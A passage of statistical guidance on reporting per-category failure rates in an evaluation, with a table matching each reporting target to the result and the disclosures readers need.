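A report can serve several of these purposes if it names the target beside each number.

| Target | Main result | What readers also need |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the listed categories | Overall rate with the standard error for a fixed list | The full list and how many prompts each category had |
| Average over a wider population | Overall rate with the standard error between categories | What the population is and how the categories were chosen |
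| One named category | Its count and exact interval | Any shrunken estimate, labelled as such, with the fitted $\rho$ |
| An untested category | Range of rates from the fitted distribution | The assumed shape and the reason for thinking the new category is similar |
| Worst category | Each category's chance of exceeding a limit, and the expected highest rate among those that look safe | The limit, the assumed costs, and when the evaluator set them |
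| Rate in use, or rate weighted by harm | Weighted rate | The weights, their source, and the result under at least one other set |

Whichever failure rate it describes, the report should give each category's raw count, as failures out of graded responses. It should also give the number of distinct prompts, the runs per prompt, and any requests a filter blocked. From the 20 counts, a reader can recalculate either standard error, try another prior or set of weights, and find the category with five failures.
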